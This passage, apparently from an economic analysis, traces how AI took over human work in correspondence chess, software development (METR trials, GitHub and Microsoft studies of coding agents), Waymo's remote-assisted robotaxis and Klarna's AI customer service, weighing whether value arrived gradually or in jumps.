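Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, describes how this work used to win games. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards 2023), he recalls a position in which programs recommended a line that left him a pawn ahead, although the resulting endgame was a certain draw. He chose a different endgame that was too far ahead for the programs to calculate but that he had worked out was winning. In 2017 he beat the Russian correspondence champion with a prepared move that at first seemed to lose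 a piece. He calls the move "human inspired and computer confirmed."

Wins then became much harder to get. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship in the 1960s with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards won a North American tournament in 1996 with nine more wins than losses, but in 2022 he needed only two more wins than losses to take the world title. One of those two wins came from a clerical error.

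In the game from that final that Edwards describes in most detail, he planned to force his opponent to advance a pawn three squares. The first part took 37 moves. He believed he could force the next advance too, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which would have let his opponent claim a draw. He tried something else, and the game was drawn after 119 moves. Edwards says such long maneuvers may be the main hope left for people now that the programs use neural networks.

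Almost every game at this level is now a draw. The 33rd championship ended in 2025 with ten joint winners. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that about 98 percent of games in many tournaments are draws. The 34th final began in December 2024, and 54 percent of its games had finished by August 2026. All of those were draws, according to *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026). Even so, entries for the first stage of the championship were 23 percent higher than in 2025.

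#### A scoring system for drawn games

Venceslav Rutar, a retired Slovenian physicist, has proposed a scoring system to separate players when nearly every game is drawn. A win earns five points and a loss none. In a draw, the player with more material left gets three points and the other gets one, or each gets two if the material is equal. A 13-player, 78-game tournament to test the system began in November 2025. If its correspondence games take as long as those in the 34th final, the full result will not be known before 2027.

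One reader of Nickel's article objected that the side with less material sometimes has the better chances. Another argued that the federation should ban programs instead. The new rules might briefly give people a gap to fill again. Existing programs are designed for ordinary wins and draws, so a person might have to judge when extra material at the end is worth pursuing. People would lose that role once someone adapted the programs to the new scoring.

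### When people stopped helping

The sources disagree about when human help stopped improving the programs' play, partly because they cover different kinds of chess. For games of about an hour a side, the best evidence is the preliminary finding from 2014. By the end of that year, the top programs were rated almost 450 points above the best human player.

*The Age of the Centaur is Over* (2017), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, concluded that a person now added "absolutely nothing" to a human-computer team, or centaur. It dated the change to December 2017, when AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself, beat the leading program of the time. But AlphaZero had played another program, not a centaur, so the match did not test this conclusion directly. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, says that human contributions were zero by 2020.

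Edwards would put the date later for correspondence chess. He thought his plans in the world final, which began in 2020, still went beyond what programs could find, and he wrote in 2023 that neural-network programs had changed the game in the previous two years. The date therefore probably ranges from 2014 for one-hour games to the early 2020s for correspondence games. One would expect people to remain useful for longer when they have days to think, because they can study a position in depth without holding up the program.

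### Whether there was a jump

The freestyle period supports the reply to the missing-piece argument. People made programs more useful while the programs still had weaknesses, and the benefit shrank as the programs improved. Removing the human players from a team would probably have weakened it in 2007, but by 2014 it might have made no noticeable difference. Nothing in the record suggests that playing strength jumped when people stopped taking part.

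Software also took over their work piece by piece. Programs searched further ahead, and Edwards describes an online database that evaluates every opening move with neural networks. People kept the job of choosing between programs the longest. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) describes a system that combines up to ten versions of AlphaZero, each trained for a different strategy, and switches to another when one gets stuck. The system played better than AlphaZero alone, so choosing between programs was still useful, but it no longer required a person.

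The correspondence results are much weaker evidence that people now add nothing. If 98 percent of games are drawn, a player who wins all the others scores 51 percent, which corresponds to a lead of only about 7 rating points. The freestyle teams' 121-point lead could not appear in such results because it would require at least a third of games to have a winner, as 38 percent did in the 2007 freestyle final. Both sides in a correspondence game also include a person, so a win shows only that one side had better preparation, computers or luck. Measuring what people add would require matching a centaur against the same program running unaided on the same hardware.

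Draws could also hide a jump. If perfect play leads to a draw, as seems likely, programs near that level cannot score much better however much they improve. Regan's method partly avoids this problem because it rates moves instead of results, but it cannot reliably rate play stronger than the program doing the analysis. Most jobs have no such limit, so a better AI could keep adding value after the person had left.

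Human time per game did not fall gradually as the programs improved, because a centaur's games took up to about two and a half hours each and needed the person throughout. Once nobody had to be present, a program could play as many games as its computers allowed. AlphaZero worked out most of known opening theory in less than a day of playing against itself. In that time, a centaur would have finished fewer than ten games. Quality can therefore change gradually during the handover to programs while quantity jumps, as would have happened with the consultants in Merali's experiment.

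Chess has a single fixed goal and every game produces a clear result, so freestyle players could find out within a few tournaments whether their own choices were helping. Some switched between automatic play and choosing the moves themselves. A firm often has to guess whether its staff are still improving an AI's work, so it may remove them too early or keep them too long. Correspondence players also stay because they enjoy the game, so their continued presence does not show that the programs need them.

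Chess also leaves out the period that matters most to the missing-piece argument, when the AI cannot finish the job on its own. A freestyle entrant with no chess skill could let a program play every game to the end, and sometimes win a tournament stage that way. People improved the programs' play, but the programs could finish a game without them.

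## Coding assistants: trials and records of use

The first AI coding assistants could suggest a few lines of code but could not finish a program, so they belong to the stage that the chess record leaves out. Programmers did the rest, though newer tools have taken over more of it. Software development also leaves a dated record of each step from the first line of code to the finished product, so researchers can check how much of a gain in writing code reaches users.

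### Three generations of tools

Autocomplete tools suggest the next lines as a programmer types. GitHub Copilot, which went on sale in June 2022, was the first to spread widely. From early 2025, programmers could instead describe a task to an agent such as Claude Code. The agent edits several files, runs the code and fixes errors while the programmer watches and approves the changes. In May 2025, GitHub and OpenAI introduced agents that take a task, work on it unsupervised and return a finished change for review. Many tools can now work either way.

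Autonomous agents had existed in basic form for two years by then. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) lists several from 2023, including AutoGPT and GPT-Engineer, that could already write files and try again after a failure. Their language models were too weak to sustain this work. The best model of the time solved 1.96 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems. This part of the record fits the missing-piece argument, since an agent that had to work alone was worth very little until its model improved. But programmers were already getting some use out of autocomplete in the same period.

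Software passes through several stages before anyone uses it. A programmer writes lines of code and saves a set of related changes as a commit. The programmer then opens a pull request, which is a request for colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the main version of the project. Periodically, the team publishes a numbered release for users. Autocomplete helps only with writing lines, while an autonomous agent can write the code, commit it and open the pull request. People usually still review the request and decide what to release.

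### Trials with programmers

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) combines three trials in which Microsoft, Accenture and a large unnamed company each gave an autocomplete tool to a random selection of their developers. Across the 4,867 developers in the trials, those with the tool completed 26 percent more tasks. The standard error was 10 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 to 46 percent. Less experienced developers gained more, as the slower translators did in Merali's experiment. The tool was therefore probably useful even though it could not finish a program, as expected from the reply to the missing-piece argument.

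METR got the opposite result in early 2025, with newer tools and more expert users. According to the programmer Simon Willison, 16 experienced developers worked on tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Over 246 tasks, they took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). They thought AI had saved them time, and their estimates of its effect were too favorable by about 40 percentage points. These developers knew their projects very well, so AI had little to add, and checking its work may have taken longer than doing it themselves.

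METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time returning developers took by 18 percent, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4 percent, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both estimates are more favorable to AI than the 2025 result, but both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

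METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most, and METR thinks its estimates are probably too low.

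Other problems made the times hard to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran and could not say how long the original task had taken. Some also said the quality of the finished work, such as how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI.

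*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for signs of the missing gains in the data METR did collect. AI saved 12 percent of the time on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and 5 percent on the rest. The developer who benefited most saved an estimated 25 percent. Assuming that half the relevant work was missing and resembled the most favorable cases in the sample, TFD estimated a saving of about 20 percent. But this adjustment cannot account for a type of task that nobody submitted. If the estimates of two hours with AI and 20 hours without it were right, AI would have saved 90 percent of the time on that developer's missing work.

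### Choosing work that suits the AI

The problem that spoiled METR's trial is also evidence of task redesign. Several developers said they now chose different kinds of tasks to use the strengths of agents. They did not have to wait until AI could do all their old work well, because they could shift their time to work it already did well.

It is harder to say how much this is worth. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours writing four pull requests. If AI lets the engineer write pull requests twice as fast, the same work takes six hours instead of eight, a productivity gain of 33 percent. If the engineer keeps splitting the day evenly, the output is four documents and eight pull requests, which would have taken 12 hours without AI. Measured on this new mix of tasks, the gain is 50 percent.

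The true gain in value is normally between the gain on the old tasks and the gain on the new ones. If value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, so that both are necessary, it rises by about 41 percent. The gap between the two measures grows when AI speeds up one task much more than the others. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the gain is 67 percent on the old tasks and 200 percent on the new ones, and value rises by 124 percent. Some of the new tasks are what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick.

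Surveys show the same gap between speed and value. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 software engineers, researchers and other technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the medians for the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. They put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. These figures rise fairly smoothly, but each respondent gave all three on the same day, as a recollection, an impression and a forecast. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and the 2025 trial had shown how wrong developers can be about their own speed.

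Records of actual use can also overstate how much AI helps. METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long work done with Claude Code would have taken seven of its staff by hand. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 times to 13 times, but METR calls them a soft upper bound on the true gain. Epoch AI gives a reason in its own analysis of work on OpenAI's Codex. Without AI, engineers would have built less, or built it differently, rather than building the same thing by hand. To find out whether the extra work matters, researchers have to follow it to the finished product.

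### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code. They combined the public record of each developer's work with Microsoft's data on who used its AI tools. They matched everyone who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with developers from the same year would have been misleading, because many developers use AI without leaving any public trace.

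The researchers compared each developer's weekly output with their average over the 11 weeks before adoption. Adopters were unusually active in the first weeks while they tried out the tool, so the main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30. The table gives the average percentage increase at each stage, rounded. The last column adds the three generations together.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside | Agents working alone | All three |
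|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228 | 741 | 658 | 1,628 |
| Files changed | 51 | 187 | 52 | 290 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 | 179 |
| Pull requests opened | 11 | 65 | 72 | 148 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 25 | 14 | 53 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | not estimated | 30 |

The cumulative gain in commits therefore rose with each generation, from about 40 percent to 140 and then 180 percent. The gain was only about 50 percent in projects and about 30 percent in releases, so most of the increase in output did not reach users.

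The 30 percent covers only autocomplete and agents working alongside the programmer. Agents working alone could not publish releases themselves, and the researchers had no good way to tell which later releases depended on the agents' code. Claude Code users published 29 percent more releases, while the estimated increases for users of GitHub's supervised agent and of Codex were close to zero. Claude Code's early users may have been more skilled, so the tool may not explain the difference.

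The percentages for commits probably overstate the rise in total output. Demirer and colleagues average each person's percentage change, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as one who goes from 20 to 40. The least active quarter of developers made 217 percent more commits with agents working alongside them, and the most active quarter made 62 percent more. Weighting the four groups by their earlier output lowers the average rise from 109 percent to about 70 percent. The same calculation for autocomplete gives about 23 percent, close to the 26 percent in the company trials.

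People may also adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues applied their method to two tools without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid account, showed no lasting increase in commits. Users of Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any computer, showed an increase of about 23 percent. Docker itself may make people more productive, so the researchers treat that figure as an upper limit on the bias from timing. The limit is small compared with the gain from agents, but not compared with autocomplete's 36 percent.

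A better model seems able to raise coding output abruptly for people who already have the tool. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the increase in commits leveled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply after the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Autocomplete users in 2022, whose model hardly changed, showed no such rise. Software releases, though, increased gradually after adoption, probably because new code takes time to reach a release.

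### An elasticity of 0.25

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a chain of weak links. At each stage, the previous stage's output has to be combined with more work, such as checking, coordinating and deciding. They used the standard formula to estimate the elasticity of substitution between one stage's output and the work done at the next, and got a best fit of 0.25. They fitted the formula to autocomplete alone because it enters the chain only at the first stage. About three quarters of a small increase in one stage's output carries through to the next stage, but a much smaller share of a large increase does.

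According to the formula, when one stage's output grows by a factor G, the next stage's output grows by a factor of (0.75 × G^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3). Autocomplete users wrote 3.28 times as many lines, so the number of files they changed should grow by a factor of about 1.54. Repeating the calculation gives the other predictions in the table. The last column shows what would happen if code were free and unlimited but people did the same amount of work at every later stage.

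| Stage | Observed gain from autocomplete | Gain in the fitted model | Gain if code were unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 59% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 32% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 9% |

In this model, autocomplete had already provided nearly all the gain available from writing code faster. Going from three times as much code to an unlimited amount would raise releases by less than half a percentage point. But if people also got twice as much done at every later stage, the number of releases would slightly more than double. Any further large gain must therefore come from the later stages.

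Agents have begun to relieve some of the bottlenecks that come after writing code, because they also help programmers understand, summarize and document changes. If agents working alongside programmers only wrote more lines of code, the fitted model would predict about 20 percent more pull requests and 9 percent more releases. The actual increases were 65 and 20 percent.

The estimate of 0.25 is much less certain than the finding that the gains shrink. Most of the evidence for such a low elasticity comes from the steep drop in gains between lines of code and files, and lines are the least reliable measure of output because the same program can be written in few lines or many. Demirer and colleagues also assume that the elasticity is the same at every stage and that people do not move their time from writing code to reviewing it. They call the model highly stylized and the result suggestive.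 The estimate is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti chose for the whole economy, but it does not confirm their choice because it measures something narrower.

### More apps but no more use

A release may also go unused, so Demirer and colleagues looked at app stores. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome browser extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. On Google Play, the Android app store, a long decline in new apps ended in early 2025 and a modest recovery followed. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, had no increase.

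Total use of these new apps was flat or falling in all three large stores, as measured by the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. During 2025, the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 percent. The new apps may be worse, or too many of them may be competing for the same users' attention, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

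Demirer and colleagues conclude that the additional apps are mostly not reaching users. Their percentages do not quite show this, because launches were also rising. The share of iPhone apps that reach ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 percent, but launches eventually grew by more than the 50 percent needed to keep the number of such apps constant. The number of apps with at least a small audience therefore probably did not fall, and the number of such Chrome extensions probably rose. But ratings and downloads are poor measures of value, and an app that replaces a worse one can help its users without adding to total use.

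App stores also leave out the software that companies write for themselves, and the GitHub study covers only public code. The study's method could identify just 24 percent of all users of GitHub's autonomous agent. Checking whether the gains also occur in ordinary commercial work requires company records.

### Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) used such records in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* to study tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft. In early 2026, the company gave its staff Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, agents that engineers instruct by typing in a text window. Engineers who started using them in the second week of January merged 24 percent more pull requests over the next four months than they would have without them, with an interval from 14.5 to 33.7 percent. The researchers estimated this baseline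 from the output of engineers who never used the agents. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if the rollout had begun three months earlier and found no effect, as expected.

The increase did not clearly fade. It was 29 percent in February and 20 percent in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. By contrast, an earlier study of the code editor Cursor in open-source projects found a gain that disappeared by the third month. Microsoft's engineers already had autocomplete, chat and an agent in their code editors, so the 24 percent increase is on top of any gain from those tools.

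Microsoft's figure is well below the 65 percent rise in pull requests in the GitHub study. The GitHub study counted requests that developers opened, while Microsoft counted those that reviewers accepted. Microsoft's engineers were also regular contributors, and the most active developers in the GitHub study gained less than the others. Microsoft's figure is probably the better guide to large software companies.

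Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared different weeks for the same engineer. Compared with weeks without an agent, engineers merged 15 percent more pull requests in weeks when they used one on three days, and 50 percent more when they used one on five or more. Part of this difference may arise because people use agents more when they have more code to write. The researchers also warn that counting pull requests favors small, frequent ones and does not measure quality. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns the maker of Copilot.

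In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) compared open-source projects before and after their first pull request from an agent, mostly in mid-2025, and found less benefit for projects that already used AI. In 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI tools, commits rose by 36 percent and added lines by 77 percent. In 117 projects that had used AI code editors, commits rose by 3 percent, and six months later both measures were below their expected level. This would suggest that a new generation of tools partly repeats the gains of the last one. However, this group is so small that its average change in commits could be anywhere from a fall of about 14 percent to a rise of 23 percent, a range that nearly includes Microsoft's result.

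Code quality fell in both groups. Warnings from software that scans code for likely defects rose by about 18 percent, and a measure of how hard the code is to understand rose by about 39 percent. Part of the second increase may have other causes, because some projects' code was already becoming more complex than expected before the agents arrived. If agents are responsible, developers will later spend some of the time saved now on maintenance, and counts of merged pull requests overstate the agents' value.

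### How teams changed their work

Many programmers write down their corrections once instead of repeating them. Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of each session, where a team can explain how the project works and what the agent should avoid. These files are so common that Demirer and colleagues used them to find more than 17,000 Claude Code users. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) links written instructions of this kind to a smaller loss of quality after a project adopts agents. Careful teams are also more likely to write instructions, so the files may not account for all of the difference.

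Automated tests do some of the checking that people would otherwise do. A test is a short program that runs part of the code and checks whether the result is right. With good tests, an agent can find its own mistake and try again before anyone looks at the change, so each attempt takes less human time. Agarwal and colleagues recommend comprehensive tests, regular tidying of the code and closer review of complicated changes, to keep the code from becoming harder to maintain. Engineers at Microsoft reported that agents also write repetitive tests faster. But an agent that misunderstands a task may write code and a test with the same error, so someone still has to know what the program is supposed to do.

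Developers can also give agents smaller pieces of work. One Microsoft engineer thought the tools suited senior developers best, because they can divide a job into parts for the AI and judge each result. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) collects developers' online posts, including one about a setup that makes an agent deliver small, easily reviewed pull requests. But developers do not always keep the work small. *Agentic Much?* (2026), which examined 129,134 GitHub projects, found that commits made with agents were larger than those by people alone. In the GitHub study, too, lines per commit did not fall after developers adopted AI.

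Programmers have also changed what they do while an agent works. A senior engineer at Microsoft said that a coding task often needed five to ten clarifying instructions, each followed by 10 to 15 minutes of waiting. That adds up to between 50 minutes and two and a half hours of waiting per task, which would make the agent seem slow to someone who sat and watched. The engineer used the time to review other people's code, read design documents or attend meetings. Other programmers ran several tasks at once or took on jobs they had always put off, such as splitting a huge collection of tests into five files.

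These changes have helped least with review. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a survey of the research, reports data from Faros AI, a company that tracks software teams, on 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of a company with a "2x" mandate, names the same problem in its title. Reviewers have to understand code that nobody on the team wrote, and may have to review several agents' work in one afternoon.

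### Gains in steps or gains held back

One reading of this record is that value arrived in steps, with each generation of tools adding to the last. Autocomplete raised releases by about 10 percent and agents working alongside programmers by another 20, while people still did the work the tools could not. The steps are sharpest for individuals, who start using a tool on a particular day, but they blend together across the industry because people start at different times. At Microsoft, engineers were much more likely to try an agent if their colleagues already used one. Total merged pull requests on GitHub had grown steadily since 2019 and began to rise faster in early 2025, without jumping to a new level.

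Another reading is that human review still holds back most of the value. The three generations together raised the number of pull requests to about 2.5 times its earlier level, but releases to only 1.3 times. If releases had kept pace, there would be about 90 percent more of them than now. If this reading is right, the missing-piece argument applies to the last human steps, and an AI that could review code reliably might deliver much of this gain quickly.

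The 90 percent estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that the additional pull requests are as worth releasing as earlier ones. METR's respondents reported a much larger gain in speed than in value, and new apps increasingly fail to find an audience, so some of the extra code is probably work that was not worth doing before. Faster review would not make that code more valuable. It would also mostly increase future output rather than release a stock of finished software, because pull requests go out of date as the code around them changes.

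How suddenly that happened would depend on how firms gave up human review. They could first let agents merge changes that are easy to test and undo, and later riskier ones. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study in which maintainers accepted 84 percent of 567 pull requests made with Claude Code, so many reviews may already end in approval. Even so, review is still useful for the failures it catches. If a firm or its customers require a person to approve every change, the gain will arrive when that rule ends, as it did in the 100-task job.

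The evidence so far fits a staged rise better than one large gain at the end. Agents have relieved part of the bottleneck while people still reviewed their work, and releases rose as a result. None of these studies measures teams that let agents review, merge and release software by themselves, and agents have improved considerably since the data ended in spring 2026, so the size of the gain from this last step is unknown. Even if releases of consumer apps suddenly doubled, the benefit would arrive more slowly, because users have to find the new apps and decide to try them. A sudden jump in value is more likely at a company that writes software for its own staff, because it does not have to wait for an audience.

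## Services that run with people behind the machine

Software teams still review most of what their agents produce, but some services have automated the main job and kept people on to support it. The best-documented example is Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 people were on duty at any one time in February 2026 to advise about 3,000 cars, which provided over 400,000 rides and drove more than four million miles a week. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes about 11,800 hours of work a week, or 1.8 minutes per ride. The cars drove about ten miles per ride, including miles without passengers, which would take a human driver half an hour at 20 miles an hour.

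If remote staff spend under two minutes on each ride, removing them would save little. Waymo's history shows whether the staff time per ride fell to that level gradually or all at once.

### Choosing where the car drives

Self-driving systems could handle ordinary traffic long before they could cope with every road and unusual event, so companies redesigned the task by keeping driverless taxis inside service areas they had chosen and tested. Waymo also maps each area in detail beforehand, including lanes, curbs, signs and traffic lights, so the car does not have to work out a street's permanent features as it drives.

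These areas have grown in many steps. The service that Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 covered 50 square miles (KTVU, 2020, *Waymo removing backup drivers from its autonomous vehicles*). Six years later, the company added nearly five times that area within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Waymo can also withdraw from roads that cause trouble, and in 2026 it kept its cars off freeways for more than two months. The pause coincided with a dip in rides (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

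Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* describes a Zoox service in the San Francisco area that takes riders from a storefront to a dozen or so hand-picked destinations. Tesla serves a huge territory, from San Jose to Berkeley, but keeps a safety driver behind the wheel of every car in California. Zoox has mostly redesigned the task, while Tesla relies on a person to handle what the car can't. Tesla can therefore cover a wide area early, but it saves no driver's time in California.

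### Advice from a distance

Remote staff deal with the situations that remain difficult inside the service area. When a car meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure, it sends a request to a pool of agents. An agent describes the scene or suggests a path, and the car can follow or reject the advice. In its reply to an inquiry by US Senator Edward Markey, the driverless truck operator Aurora (2026) compares this to the help that dispatchers give human drivers. Waymo's reply says that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers. Tesla goes further than the others by letting its staff drive a stuck car remotely, as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour.

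Remote agents sometimes give cars wrong advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. Waymo says its cars can refuse unsafe suggestions, but this car did not refuse the agent's.

All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to say how often people step in. Waymo says requests per mile have fallen a great deal but gives no figure. According to Hubbard's analysis of California data, Waymo's remote team helped with 161,824 stops in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, but stops per ride rose by about a fifth because the cars drove many more miles without passengers. Two quarters are too few to contradict Waymo's claim about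 the longer trend. The count may also leave out short requests, since California's definition of a "stoppage event" covers only stops of two minutes or more.

A power failure in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 showed how a small remote staff can hold up a robotaxi service. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent before proceeding, and wait for the answer. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). But from about 5 p.m. the cars sent more requests than the agents could answer promptly. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service within an hour. In a filing with state regulators, Waymo (2026) counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes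 in the affected area, though dark signals did not cause all of them.

Seventy people can serve 3,000 cars only if the cars need help at different times. Waymo responded with another redesign that lets it mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they send fewer requests for help. More staff would also have helped, but most would have had nothing to do on a normal day.

### Speed and attention

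Remote assistance avoids AI Impacts' exception about speed and steering by giving people only the questions that can wait. Waymo's agents take seconds to answer. A car moving at 30 miles an hour travels 220 feet in five seconds, so an agent could not steer it around a child who ran into the road. Waymo relies entirely on the car to avoid collisions.

The exception applied while every car had a safety driver, because each car needed its own person. But a computer can also supplement a human driver's attention. Automatic emergency braking monitors the road continuously and brakes if the driver fails to react. This makes the driver safer but doesn't free any of the driver's time.

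A self-driving system therefore had to become good enough at everything that needs a quick reaction before one person could look after several cars. The missing-piece argument describes those skills well. People could supply the other skills remotely because these were needed only occasionally and a delay of a few seconds was acceptable.

### Removing the safety driver

Removing the safety driver from a car immediately cut human driving time from the whole ride to a small fraction of it, but the change took more than a year across the service. Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020) reports that a few hundred selected customers began riding without safety drivers in the summer of 2019. Waymo (2020) says that 5 to 10 percent of its 2020 rides were fully driverless before it opened the driverless service to the public that October. KTVU reports a total of 1,000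 to 2,000 rides a week before the pandemic, so there were probably no more than about 200 driverless rides a week at first.

Waymo's ridership took off several years after its first public driverless rides, rising tenfold between May 2024 and March 2026. It reached 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Reaches 50,000 Paid Customer Trips A Week*, 2024) and passed 100,000 that August (Mathews, *Alphabet’s robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone after doubling ridership*, 2024). It then reached 250,000 in April 2025 and 500,000 in March 2026 (InsideEVs, *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*). Even without drivers, Waymo had to build cars, map cities and obtain permits, each of which limited how fast it could grow.

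The financial gain also appears to have been gradual. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) cites International Energy Agency findings that a driver can account for more than half the cost of a conventional taxi, yet driverless rides still cost passengers more than ordinary ride-hailing in the United States and China. Expensive sensors, extra maintenance and control centers offset part of the saving on drivers, and a new service with few cars may also be able to charge more.

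The service also depends on many people who neither drive nor advise the cars. Salvador describes a 2024 cost model by Leah Kaplan, Lola Nurullaeva and John Paul Helveston, in which replacing conventional taxis with driverless ones cut frontline jobs by 57 to 76 percent. The remaining jobs would be for cleaners, mechanics, field crews and others, so the 1.8 minutes of remote help per ride understates the human work involved. If AI could one day do those jobs too, there would be a second handover of work from people to AI, probably spread over several kinds of work.

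Removing the safety driver was a necessary step and a large change for each car, but Waymo's output rose over the following years as the company added cars and territory.

### Customer service from suggestions to replacement

In customer service, firms first used AI to suggest replies for their staff to send. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 support agents at a large software company. The tool read customers' messages and suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced it to agents at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who did not yet have it.

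Agents with the tool resolved 14 percent more issues an hour. Novices and less skilled agents resolved 34 percent more, while the most experienced gained almost nothing. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. Most of the rollout happened about two years before ChatGPT appeared, when no language model could have run a support desk alone. The study is therefore good early evidence that AI can be useful while it still lacks some of the skills a job requires. As in Merali's translation experiment, the AI mostly made up for people's weaknesses, here by passing on what the best agents tended to say.

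But 14 percent more issues an hour means only about 12 percent less time on each. A company saves far more when AI handles a conversation without a human agent. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made that change in a month. 10minhotel's *Klarna changes its AI tune and again recruits humans for customer service* reports that in February 2024 Klarna's new AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer service chats, two thirds of the total. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents, according to Fortune (2024).

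In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began to recruit freelance agents who could log in and work from home. Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy* quotes his promise that there would be "always a human if you want". Under the redesigned service, AI would handle most inquiries, and a person would be available to customers who preferred one.

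After the announcement, Klarna's AI still handled two thirds of inquiries, according to the company. (Maginative puts the original share at 75 percent.) Klarna also reported 25 percent fewer repeat issues than before the AI's launch. So the AI's share jumped in one month and then stayed about the same for over a year, with people handling the rest.

The two thirds of inquiries that Klarna's AI handled were probably much less than two thirds of the work. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* says that Klarna was still using "the few thousand human agents" of outside contractors in 2025. If 2,000 agents handled the other third and the AI did the work of 700, the AI would account for about a quarter of the total work, and each inquiry that reached a person would take nearly six times as much work as one that did not. This estimate is rough because contractors may also answer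 telephone calls or do other work. But it suggests why AI's share of chats can change suddenly without an equally large change in cost. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its 2024 profit, less than 2 percent of its revenue.

Klarna later reported that its revenue had grown by 104 percent since the end of 2022 while its headcount fell by 49 percent. Those figures cover the whole company and probably leave out the contractors' staff, so they cannot show how much of the change came from AI in customer service.

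### Editing what a machine has translated

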